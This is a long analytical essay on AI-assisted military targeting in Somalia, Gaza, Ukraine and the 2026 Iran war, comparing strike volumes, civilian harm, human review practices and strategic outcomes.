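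Their experiment went further than Talbert proposes, because participants had to answer before they saw any advice. Operational systems typically show the recommendation first, so the cadets' low rate of automation bias may depend partly on a safeguard that a working headquarters lacks.

Hiding the score adds a step and, if the score is reliable, also prevents reviewers from using it to decide which cases need 40 minutes and which need only five. A supervisor could address this by using the scores to distribute the work, while the reviewers see only the evidence.

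The last safeguard requires an officer to explain in one sentence, before each strike, why the target meets the criteria at that moment. If the officer cannot, approval pauses. At a minute each, 1,000 explanations would take nearly 17 hours, or only 7 percent of the reviewers' time. But tired officers can paste the same sentence all day, and Talbert warns that such compliance can become a ritual. The requirement would help strategy more if officers also had to name the objective each strike serves, because they could then object to a valid target that serves none.

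Talbert accepts that these measures may be impractical in missile defence, where seconds matter, and that people under pressure will find ways around them. He wants forces to keep them for decisions with irreversible consequences. He also asks that software make a recommendation as easy to challenge as to accept, because people will approve by default if approving takes one click and asking a question takes five clicks. The proposals are sensible, but Talbert reports no trial of how many errors they prevent.

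Armed forces could measure how volume affects reviewers by slipping recommendations known to be wrong into an exercise and counting how many they catch at 20, 100 and 300 recommendations per shift, with and without each safeguard. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans. The test would also have to count the correct recommendations that reviewers reject, or those who reject the most would appear to be the best. Forces do not publish error rates at different review loads, so outsiders cannot tell at what volume a human check stops working.

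## What faster targeting achieved in Somalia, Gaza and Ukraine

Three recent wars offer evidence of what happens when software starts to give a force far more targets. In Somalia and Gaza, the side with the software was much stronger than its opponents, who were armed groups living among civilians. Ukraine is defending itself against a larger state. In each war, the rules, the enemy's tactics or the supply of weapons changed along with the software, so simply comparing results before and after its introduction can mislead.

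### Somalia: an early AI tool and looser rules

In December 2017 the Project Maven team installed its first object-recognition software at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia. US special forces there used drones to hunt al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group that fights the Somali government. The software marked people and vehicles in drone video but did much less than the later Maven Smart System.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The first, second and fourth rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The third row follows from the first two.

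| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the 54 additional civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

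The rise in harm per strike is less certain than the rise in strikes. The shares in the last row amount to about 9 harmful strikes in the first period and 31 in the second. If the true share had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap between the shares that large about a quarter of the time. The figures still don't support the claim that AI made the strikes safer.

There is good reason to doubt that the software drove the increase. In her history of Project Maven, the journalist Katrina Manson found that the operators in Somalia thought the first version useless and disconnected it (reviewed in Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), she explains that the software judged each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and that it labelled everything in view.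 A Maven contractor later joined the analysts and persuaded them to try again. During one live raid the software found a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

Even a correct detection can lead to a disputed strike. Shabibi describes the 2019 raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, but people had to judge who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. Barakat, who survived but lost an arm, later said that he and the two friends killed in the strike were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

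The rules for strikes in Somalia also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions (The Intercept, 2019). Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the old rules had required near certainty before a strike and that the change made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. Bot Mutiny adds that lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

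These dates make it harder to compare the periods before and after Maven arrived. The new rules began about nine months before Maven, so they also applied during part of the "before" period, and the operators left the software disconnected for some of the "after" period. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot separate those strikes from the others.

Later strike counts make it somewhat easier to separate the effect of the rules from that of the software. DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) cites a count by the research group New America of 124 US strikes in 2025, more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined. Strikes under Biden must therefore have averaged fewer than 31 a year, compared with about 76 a year in the Airwars count for the two years after Maven arrived. Strikes became rarer under Biden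 even though Maven improved greatly in those years. They rose again after Trump returned to office and loosened the rules a second time. Airwars and New America may count differently, but the number of strikes seems to have followed changes in the rules more closely than improvements in the software.

The US strikes have not defeated al-Shabaab. United Nations experts estimated in 2022 that it had 7,000 to 12,000 fighters. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that the strike of 29 November 2026 hit an area about 75 miles from Mogadishu, the capital, where government troops were fighting the group heavily. Al-Shabaab might have taken more ground without the strikes, so its survival does not prove them useless. US Africa Command stopped publishing its estimates of casualties and civilian harm in 2025, which makes the strikes' effect harder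 to judge.

### Gaza: ending the shortage of targets

In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force ran out of targets. Yuval Abraham, a journalist at the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, says the air force sometimes bombed the same places twice to keep up the pressure. In 2019 the military set up a targets division, with hundreds of staff, to solve the shortage of targets.

The division uses a system called the Gospel, which mainly recommends buildings and other structures as targets. It searches surveillance data for patterns that resemble earlier targets and passes its recommendations to an analyst, who decides whether to send them on. After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that analysts had thrown away the data on places they had judged not to be targets. The software therefore had many examples of targets but few of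 non-targets. Another program, Fire Factory, assigns approved targets to aircraft, calculates their bomb loads and proposes a schedule, cutting hours of work to minutes.

Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that the division had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in May 2021 it produced 100 a day, of which the military attacked half. That is a 730-fold increase, but the division had new staff as well as new software. Only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war came from the Gospel. A lecturer interviewed by the American broadcaster NPR estimated that 20 intelligence officers would find 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, whereas the Gospel found 200 in 10 to 12 days. On those figures, the software was 50 to 120 times as fast as the officers.

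According to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers cited in 2024 by +972 and its sister publication Local Call, Lavender rates how closely Palestinian men resemble known members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one point it listed as many as 37,000 of them. The Israeli military approved Lavender's wide use after checking a sample and finding it 90 percent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 men were listed wrongly.

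One officer said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Another officer defended the practice, arguing that in wartime a junior militant does not merit more of an analyst's time and that the army had to accept some errors.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and says its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an army can require independent review while some of its officers, under pressure, barely carry it out. Outsiders can't tell how common the 20-second review was.

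When the shortage of targets ended, Israel's pace of bombing rose less than the output of its targets division. Israel struck about 136 targets a day during the 11-day war in 2021. In the first ten weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it struck more than 22,000, or a little over 300 a day. The daily rate more than doubled, though the 2021 campaign had already used the Gospel to some extent. The larger change was that Israel could sustain this pace for months.

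The targets also changed. Before the war, according to the officers, the military bombed private homes only to kill a small number of senior commanders. After Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, it also bombed the homes of junior members, often with unguided bombs because it did not want to use expensive ones on them. +972 reported that in the first weeks officers could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. The military says it judges proportionality case by case.

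People, not software, decided to target junior members at home, and these accounts fit Lindsay's suspicion that loose rules of engagement explain more of the deaths than deference to machines does. But permission to bomb those homes would have mattered much less without a way to find thousands of junior members. Other causes of the deaths were the shock of 7 October, a steady supply of American bombs, and an enemy that fought from tunnels under a crowded city.

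The Israeli government's three main stated aims in October 2023 were to destroy Hamas as a military and governing power, bring home the hostages, and make sure Gaza could not threaten Israel again. The results were mixed when the ceasefire began in October 2025.

| Aim | Position after the ceasefire |
|---|---|
| Destroy Hamas's military power | Israel had killed most of its senior leaders and largely stopped its rocket fire, but Hamas kept its weapons and thousands of fighters |
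| End Hamas's rule | Israeli troops held a little over half of Gaza, and Hamas policed most of the rest |
| Free the hostages | All the living hostages were home by 13 October 2025, most of them through negotiated exchanges; troops had rescued eight alive |
| Remove the threat from Gaza | Much reduced, but dependent on a disarmament that Hamas had not carried out when the ceasefire's second phase began in January 2026 |

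By then, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 deaths, without separating fighters from civilians. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, said in January 2025 that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. If he was right, Hamas could replace the junior members killed in strikes, and the war may have helped it recruit their replacements.

Senior Israelis also complained that the policy was incomplete. In May 2024 Yoav Gallant, the defence minister, publicly criticised the cabinet for not deciding who would govern Gaza in place of Hamas, a question that no list of targets could settle. A month later the military's chief spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that the army could not make Hamas disappear. Supporters of the campaign answer that military pressure forced Hamas to release the hostages. That may be partly true, since a negotiated result can depend on force,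 but it does not show that the pressure required strikes on tens of thousands of targets.

### Ukraine: a defender that keeps score

Ukraine should be a favourable case for rapid, high-volume targeting. Its main aim, to stop the Russian army and survive as an independent state, is clear, and anyone can check on a map whether the front line has moved.

Ukraine's main decision aid is Delta, which the volunteer technology group Aerorozvidka first developed in 2015. It combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and troop reports into one shared picture of the battlefield (Averre, 2026, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*). Commanders used it in the defence of Kyiv in 2022, and by August 2025 the armed forces had adopted it at every level. A related program, Avengers, searches more than 100,000 video streams a month for military equipment.

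American software has also helped Ukraine. By May 2022, Kraus reports, the XVIII Airborne Corps was using Maven to find Russian targets and passing their locations to Ukraine. The corps shared 70 locations on some days and 267 on the busiest. The Americans called them "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States had joined the war.

Delta also feeds a reward scheme, the Army of Drones Bonus, which Ukraine began as a pilot in August 2024. A drone crew uploads video of a strike, specialists in Kyiv verify it, and the unit earns points that it can spend on drones and other equipment in an online shop called Brave1 Market. Officials change the value of each kind of target as the war changes. Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025) and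 Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, together give this history:

| Period | Points | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| First values | 2 or 3 for killing an infantryman, 40 for destroying a tank | |
| First half of 2025 | 6 for an infantryman | Crews were neglecting infantry, and Russia was sending more small groups |
| June to September 2025 (accounts differ) | 12 for an infantryman | Russia relied increasingly on small assault groups |
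| By November 2025 | 25 for a drone operator, 120 for using a drone to capture a soldier | Operators are dangerous, and Ukraine can exchange prisoners |
| December 2026 | A jet-powered attack drone is worth five times an ordinary one | Ukraine wants air defence units to shoot down more of them |

The first change is the best evidence that the points affect which targets crews attack. Shevko reports that when an infantryman was worth only 3 points, some crews chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. Commanders argued about this at a monthly meeting and raised the value. Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme and is now defence minister, told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes."

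The effect of the later increase is harder to judge. The Guardian reports that drone teams killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as the previous October, and attributes this partly to the doubled reward. In 2026 Fedorov told The Kyiv Independent that the increase had "paid off". But Russia was sending more soldiers forward on foot, so crews would have hit more infantry even with the old reward. More units had also joined the scheme.

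The points have also rewarded unwanted behaviour. One soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits and struck disabled vehicles again to earn more points. Shevko describes units that kept intelligence from their neighbours or moved drones away from quiet sectors, leaving those sectors exposed. A strike usually counts only if two drones film it, so a crew that flies 15 kilometres behind the front may earn nothing for a valuable hit. Oleksandr Karpiuk, an officer and drone pilot, complained in 2025 that crews no longer had a reason to hunt the air defence systems that shoot down Ukraine's most expensive aircraft.

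This resembles the trouble with the body count in Vietnam, except that verification makes it hard to invent a hit and officials correct the point values within months. Officials also reward reconnaissance units for marking targets that another unit strikes, which gives those units a reason to share what they find. Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a leading drone regiment, blames the abuses on a minority of selfish commanders. His crews sometimes receive orders to attack low-scoring targets, and he told The Guardian that the task comes before the points.

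The number of targets hit by drones has risen very quickly. Volodymyr Zelensky, the President of Ukraine, put it at 819,737 for 2025. Averre reports more than 2 million by mid-November 2026, with the monthly figure rising from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October.

Russian casualties do not seem to have risen with the number of hits. Zelensky put the number killed or badly wounded in December 2025 at 35,000, and Fedorov gave a slightly higher figure for March 2026. The defence ministry's total for 2026 up to mid-November was more than 320,000, or roughly 30,000 a month. Hits more than doubled during the year while casualties stayed about level or fell, so the number of hits is a poor guide to Russian casualties. These are Ukrainian figures and may not all count the same things. The extra hits may also have helped Ukraine by destroying drones, vehicles and ammunition.

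The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that in January Zelensky called about 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level", because that would exceed the reinforcements Russia could send. Ukraine remained well short of this target, although Fedorov said in May that for five months in a row Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilise.

In the spring of 2026 there was some evidence from the front line that the Ukrainian approach was working. Analysts at the Black Bird Group in Finland judged that the Russian offensive had lost momentum since late 2025, and Ukraine had stopped the invaders in several places. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment told The Washington Post that losses on this scale kept Russia from building up reserves. Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst in Vienna, cautioned that Russia would not run out of men. Kofman also said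 that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war, and that Ukraine most needed to strike further behind the front. The scheme had favoured strikes closer to the front, because deep strikes are the hardest to film.

By December 2026 Ukraine had survived as a state, but the war continued. Delta and the points probably helped Ukraine survive. Western weapons, Russia's heavy losses in infantry assaults and Ukraine's drone industry also helped, and no published figures separate their effects.

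### Did the software cause the results?

Strikes and targeting software are probably linked partly because governments adopt the software when they already want more strikes. Israel created its targets division because its air force kept running out of targets, and the Pentagon wanted Maven to find targets faster. A government that wants more strikes is also likely to loosen its rules and order more bombs at about the same time, so strikes would rise after the software arrived even if the software contributed little.

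The effects of software, policy and institutions would be easier to separate if one changed while the others stayed the same. Somalia under Biden comes close, with better software, stricter rules and fewer strikes. So does Ukraine's first increase in the points for infantry, when officials changed the reward but left Delta in place. Both cases support the view that policy and institutions determine how the software is used. Gaza offers no similar comparison because the demand for targets, the looser rules and the heavy use of Lavender all came within weeks of 7 October. Without the software, Israel might have bombed far fewer homes, or it might have bombed whole districts without identifying individual targets.

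None of the three wars offers much support for the theory that the faster side wins. Al-Shabaab and Hamas, like the insurgents in Iraq, could often hide and wait rather than react. Russia has to react, but it has also adapted. Kofman described the Russian and Ukrainian drone forces in the spring of 2026 as being in "relative parity at the tactical level".

Ukraine could learn more from its own data than outsiders can. Officials could raise the points crews earn for a target in a few sectors first, then compare what crews attacked and how far the front line moved in those sectors and in the rest.

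## The Iran war of 2026: many targets struck, aims unmet

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest test so far of high-volume targeting. The US government published its aims and its target counts, so outsiders can compare the two.

### 13,000 targets in 38 days

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US name for the campaign. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, by the law professor Michael Schmitt, puts the figure for the first day of the 1991 air war against Iraq at just over 150.

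The White House's *Peace Through Strength* reports more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. O'Connor writes that the force reached that number within a month, but US Central Command's figures match the White House's. Axios' *Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran* cites a Pentagon count of just over 11,000 after 29 days. On these rounded figures, the pace fell from about 380 targets a day in the first 29 days to about 220 in the last nine. The software had presumably not slowed, so something else probably limited the pace, such as the supply of munitions or of targets worth hitting.

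The White House breaks down only part of the total, including more than 2,000 command posts and similar targets, 1,500 air defence targets, 1,450 arms industry targets and 600 naval targets. All the published categories together come to about 7,500, leaving some 5,500 strikes, or more than 40 percent, undescribed.

The Maven Smart System was central to the targeting. In The Washington Institute's account, Brennan describes it as combining hundreds of intelligence sources to identify and rank targets. Anthropic's language model Claude added a reasoning layer inside Maven, and Lattice, a system from the arms company Anduril, combined sensor data. There is no public data on how many of the 13,000 targets the software found first, how many of its suggestions people rejected, or how long they spent on each. Maven probably sped up the campaign a lot, but nobody outside the military can measure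 by how much.

### From ceasefire to blockade

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba soon succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and at oil facilities in the Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage that normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

A ceasefire in April ended the 38 days of major combat. The White House announced that Iran had agreed to reopen the strait, but control of it remained in dispute. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding. The Irish Times' *What is in the US-Iran deal* (2026) lists its main terms as 60 more days of ceasefire, an open strait, and the start of nuclear negotiations. The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) reports that on 18 June tankers sailed through the strait and the United States lifted its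 naval blockade.

The memorandum held for about three weeks. Iran then began attacking merchant ships, the United States struck Iranian targets in return, and President Trump declared the ceasefire over. The United States bombed Iran with increasing intensity for nearly two weeks. *U.S. military has paused its airstrikes on Iran* (Finley, Magdy and Superville, 2026) links this bombing to Iran's renewed closure of the strait. Trump paused the strikes on 24 July and announced another round on 2 August. The two sides reached another truce later that month. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reports that neither of the year's two main diplomatic efforts had produced a lasting agreement.

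Trump then turned to economic pressure. On 19 August he promised "economic warfare and isolation" on an unprecedented scale, according to Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (2026). By early December the blockade of Iranian ports had turned back at least 163 vessels. ABC News' *Ball in America's court, Araghchi says amid stalled peace talks* (2026) reports that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far fewer than in the spring.

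### The aims and the results

In late March a White House official told Axios that the war had four goals: destroying Iran's ballistic missile capacity, destroying its navy, eliminating its proxies (the armed groups it supports abroad), and guaranteeing that it never has a nuclear weapon. At times Trump also seemed to want a new government in Tehran. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, reopening it became another aim.

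The middle column of the table below gives the American account, mainly from the White House. The last column draws on CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, PBS and the nuclear inspectors' reports.

| Aim | American account | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the missile force | Most missiles and launchers destroyed, along with over 85 percent of the arms industry | Trump had lowered his estimate of missiles destroyed from 90 to 82 percent by May, and Iran could still attack across the region |
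| Destroy the navy | 150 warships and every submarine destroyed | Iran was still threatening ships and sending out mine-laying drones |
| Eliminate the proxies | Iran can no longer arm them | The Houthis, whom Iran backs in Yemen, were still fighting |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | Iran had lost the missiles that shielded its nuclear programme | Inspectors could not verify the uranium stockpile |
| Change the regime (at times) | The leadership was shattered | Khamenei's son was in power |
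| Reopen the strait (added later) | US forces had guided more than 4,000 ships out of the Gulf | Iran demanded seven conditions for reopening it, and attacks on ships continued |

The nuclear result is the most awkward for the campaign, because preventing an Iranian bomb was its main justification. Iran has 972 pounds (441 kilograms) of uranium enriched to near weapons grade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspection body, has been unable to check this stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

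The IAEA already lacked this information on 27 February, the day before the first strikes of the 2026 war, according to a confidential report described in Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The next reports came in June, and The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* found almost nothing new in them. The strikes may have buried or destroyed some of the uranium, but nobody can confirm this without inspectors on the ground, and Iran argues that the bombing makes their access impossible. In early December, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Ayatollah Mojtaba Khamenei gives no permission for nuclear talks* reported that the new leader had not authorised nuclear negotiations.

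Some writers see a better outcome. Small Wars Journal's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026), a survey of the debate, includes Lance Gordon's argument that the strikes have indefinitely limited Iran's ability to project nuclear, conventional or proxy power. He compares this to American policy towards Iraq after 1991, when the United States contained Saddam Hussein's government without removing it. Iran is probably weaker militarily than it was in February. But containment is a less ambitious aim than those the White House announced, and in Iraq it required twelve years of patrols and sanctions.

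### Admiral Cooper's claim

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defined three of these: destroying Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy, and its arms industry. Caine's list omitted two of the president's four goals, which concerned Iran's proxies and its nuclear programme, so a commander could meet every military objective while those two goals remained unmet.

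Some of the evidence for Cooper's claim goes beyond strike counts to measures of effectiveness, which describe how the enemy's behaviour changed. Iran's air force made 30 to 100 flights a day before the war and none by the ceasefire. A White House official said in late March that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 90 percent. The absence of flights is ambiguous, because Iran could have been hiding its surviving aircraft, but American aircraft clearly controlled the sky.

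Whether the campaign met its objectives depends on how they are worded. In May, Cooper told the Senate that it had met its objectives to "significantly degrade" Iran's forces, according to CBS News' *CENTCOM chief tells senators Iran's hold on Strait of Hormuz has weakened*. That is a fair description, but Caine's version was stricter. He said the purpose of destroying the arms industry was to ensure that Iran could not rebuild its ability to project power abroad. By July Iran had attacked Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Jordan and Qatar, so it could still project power, whether with rebuilt weapons or surviving ones.

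A high percentage of targets destroyed can be misleading, as with Iran's naval mines. Cooper reported that more than 700 airstrikes had destroyed over 90 percent of Iran's roughly 8,000 mines. That could still leave several hundred, and a few dozen in the right place might be enough to keep tankers away. Bloomberg Government's *US Destroyed Most of Iran's Sea Mines, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that in his written statement to Congress, Cooper emphasised how much equipment his forces had destroyed and did not address Iran's continued control of the strait.

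### When the target list ran out

On 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, Trump told Axios (2026) that it would end soon because there was "practically nothing left to target". At the campaign's average pace, American forces would have struck about 4,000 targets by then and would strike about 9,000 more later. The early pace was probably faster than average, but thousands of strikes certainly remained.

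In May the Pentagon prepared another target list in case talks failed. EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026) describes the new targets, which include underground facilities and dispersed mobile launchers, as harder to strike than those on the first list.

The clearest account of US forces running out of targets concerns the July bombing around the Strait of Hormuz. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) cites two unnamed people who knew Cooper's position. They said he advised that two weeks of strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, that his forces had hit most of the designated targets, and that continuing was pointless. One option was to resume major combat and strike the 20 percent of Epic Fury targets that US forces had not hit in the spring. Central Command declined to comment. Reuters' *Iran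 says it will halt strikes as long as US bombing pause holds* (2026) also reports that advisers told Trump they were running out of targets and worried about depleting the arsenal.

The exhausted list therefore covered only the July campaign, not everything worth hitting in Iran. If the 13,000 targets struck by April were the other 80 percent of the Epic Fury list, about 3,250 remained. This figure is rough because analysts may have found some of the 13,000 after the war began.

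The number of targets struck was a poor measure of success. In July, nearly all the targets on the list had been struck, but the strait was still effectively closed. Schmitt explains that this was because Iran's strategy depends less on how many weapons it has than on whether shipowners believe it might use them.

Suppose Iran can hit one in every ten tankers that try to pass, and bombing reduces this to one in a hundred. The danger has fallen by 90 percent, but the owner of a ship and cargo worth $200 million still faces an average loss of $2 million per voyage, and the crew may refuse to sail. The owner decides whether to send the ship based on the threat that remains, which is the hardest part to find and bomb.

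Planners can also keep adding targets. A week after the pause, Axios' *Trump considering strikes on Iranian energy targets within days* (2026) reported that the president was seriously considering attacks on energy and infrastructure to make Iran accept American terms in the talks. A new category of targets can quickly refill the list whether or not striking them would change Iran's policy, so the number of targets left is a poor guide to when a war should end.

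One encouraging sign is that Cooper, who had a very fast targeting system, reportedly looked at what the strikes were achieving, judged that they had reached their limit, and recommended stopping. But it isn't clear whether he would have given the same advice if the software had just supplied another thousand targets around the strait.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed at least 168 people, over 100 of them children under 12, according to United Nations and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

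The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found from old satellite images that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Outdated intelligence is therefore the best-supported explanation for the strike. If the target file still listed the building as part of the base, it was about ten or more years out of date.

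Other explanations are that officers ignored a warning about the building or relied too heavily on AI, but the public evidence for both is weaker. Livingstone interviewed a Ukrainian drone developer who thinks the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The existence of that danger does not show that it caused this mistake, which careless staff could have made without AI.

The missing evidence includes the target file, the date when anyone last compared it with a new image, and the names of the systems that handled it. It is also unclear whether Maven nominated the building or only passed on an older entry, how long the reviewers spent on it, and what happened to any doubts they raised.

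The large number of targets could still have contributed to the strike on the school, even if the software made no mistake. Suppose one target file in 200 is dangerously out of date. A first-day list of 150 targets, like the one in 1991, would contain fewer than one such file on average, and a list of 1,000 would contain five. A staff that strikes almost seven times as many targets has to catch a much larger share of the errors to keep the number of bad strikes the same. Software could help, because image recognition is good at comparing old and new images of a site. A system that flagged every target with a new wall or playground might have saved the school.

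Civilian deaths can also hinder the campaign itself. Schmitt recalls the American strike on the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad in 1991, which killed hundreds of civilians. After this mistake, attacks near the centre of the city were severely restricted for the rest of the war.

### Which view fits the war

The Iran war seems at first to be a serious failure for the theory that the faster side wins. Schmitt thinks the opening attack got inside Iran's decision cycle, as Boyd's followers would want. But Iran had a new leader within hours, and without needing to match the American tempo, it attacked shipping and neighbouring states, where American control of the air counted for little.

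Advocates of speed can reply that the United States wasted its advantage. According to Schmitt, no follow-on operation was ready to exploit the confusion of the first days, so the benefit of moving first soon faded. This reply defends the theory but makes speed much less important, because victory then depends on a plan for what comes next. Speed did help with narrower tasks, such as getting threat warnings to cockpits.

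Schmitt also describes how a fast start can weaken a side's bargaining position. Bombing pressures a government partly through the threat of further damage. The United States hit many of the most valuable targets first and killed the supreme leader on the opening night, before any bargaining, which showed Iran's rulers that their survival was at stake. After that, it could threaten only more of what Iran had already endured. A slower campaign might have left the United States with more to threaten, but it would also have given Iran time to hide its missiles.

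Feldstein blames the focus on outputs, and told O'Connor that wars such as this one had surprised leaders who relied on that focus. There is good evidence of it. Trump treated a shortage of targets as a sign that the war would soon end, and the White House official who defended the campaign in March said the military was "meeting or surpassing all of its benchmarks". Schmitt sees a related drift from early strikes on targets with a clear purpose to steadily destroying whatever Iran had left.

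The evidence that volume itself left too little time for judgment is weaker, because senior staff do not seem to have been too busy to see the problem. Schmitt writes that American military leaders anticipated that Iran might close the strait, and that politicians rejected the premise. Cooper, too, seems to have recognised when the July strikes had stopped being useful. Some of the worst consequences may also have come from the first strikes. The invented example of diminishing returns assumed that every strike has equally bad consequences, but killing a head of state may have had worse consequences than thousands of later strikes on radars and warehouses.

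The high volume of strikes used up weapons. The Axios article from the end of March cites a figure of more than 850 Tomahawks fired in four weeks, from stocks that were already low. By July, Caine was privately warning that a shortage of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles, could leave American forces and their allies exposed.

The institutional view fits this war best. Schmitt makes the case in Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury*, measuring the campaign against the ideas of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote that war is a political instrument. On the first day, Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. Within days, Vice President JD Vance was calling regime change "incidental" to stopping a nuclear weapon, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of Iran's missiles and navy. The White House settled on four aims and later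 added reopening the strait, which had been open before the war. Schmitt calls the result "a limited military success in the service of a strategic failure".

Each aim calls for different targets. Clausewitz used the term "centre of gravity" for the thing on which an enemy's power depends. Schmitt argues that for stopping a nuclear weapon, this was the enriched uranium, whose location was uncertain, while for changing the regime, it was the whole system of government, which could replace a dead leader. If no one chose between these aims, a staff would spread its strikes across the uranium, the government, the missiles and the ships, and each target could look reasonable on its own.

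Schmitt wrote after the campaign had gone wrong, but the conflicting statements date from the war's first days, so his argument does not depend on hindsight.

Unclear aims were only part of the problem. Preventing a nuclear weapon was a clear enough goal, but bombing could not ensure it because aircraft cannot verify what is in a tunnel. Arquilla makes a similar argument, treating Iran as another failure of strategic air power, with AI added. If he is right, a president with consistent aims and the same bombers would also have struggled.

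The software's defenders can reasonably argue that Maven did not cause the failure. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, and people, not targeting tools, chose the aims and rejected the warning about the strait. But doing the task well is only the first row of the table for the river bridge, and this defence does not show that Maven helped the United States achieve its aims.

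### Did fast targeting make the war look easy?

The most serious criticism of fast targeting is that it makes leaders more willing to go to war. A president whose staff can produce 1,000 targets for the first day might expect a short and easy war.

Software can't have made the war much cheaper, because nearly all the expense is in ships, aircraft and munitions. Axios put operating costs at about $1 billion a day in March, or some $2.6 million per target. If AI let 20 people do the work of 2,000, and each of the other 1,980 would have cost $200,000 a year, the saving would be about $1.1 million a day, or roughly 0.1% of operating costs.

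Expectations about time are a more plausible route. The day after the war began, Trump described it as a four- to five-week operation. The bombing lasted about that long, ending after 38 days. His forecast was quite good for the bombing, which depended mainly on American planning, but very poor for the part of the war that depended on Iran. Fast targeting makes the length of a bombing campaign easier to predict, and a leader could easily mistake the length of the campaign for the length of the war.

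No public evidence shows that this happened. Schmitt lists the optimistic assumptions behind the campaign: that killing Khamenei would shake the regime, that Iran would see the attack as limited, that it would leave the strait open, that the Gulf states would stay out of the fighting, and that military losses would lead to concessions. These are all guesses about how people would react. Leaders can make such guesses without fast software, and they made similar mistakes long before Maven.

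The confidence probably had other sources too. The war of June 2025 had been short, and Trump still compares Iran with Venezuela, where he says the United States won in a day (CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*). But the government also had warnings. Brett McGurk, a former presidential envoy, says in AlterNet's *War-gamer exposes Trump's fatal miscalculation in Iran* that he had war-gamed the Iran plan several times under different administrations.

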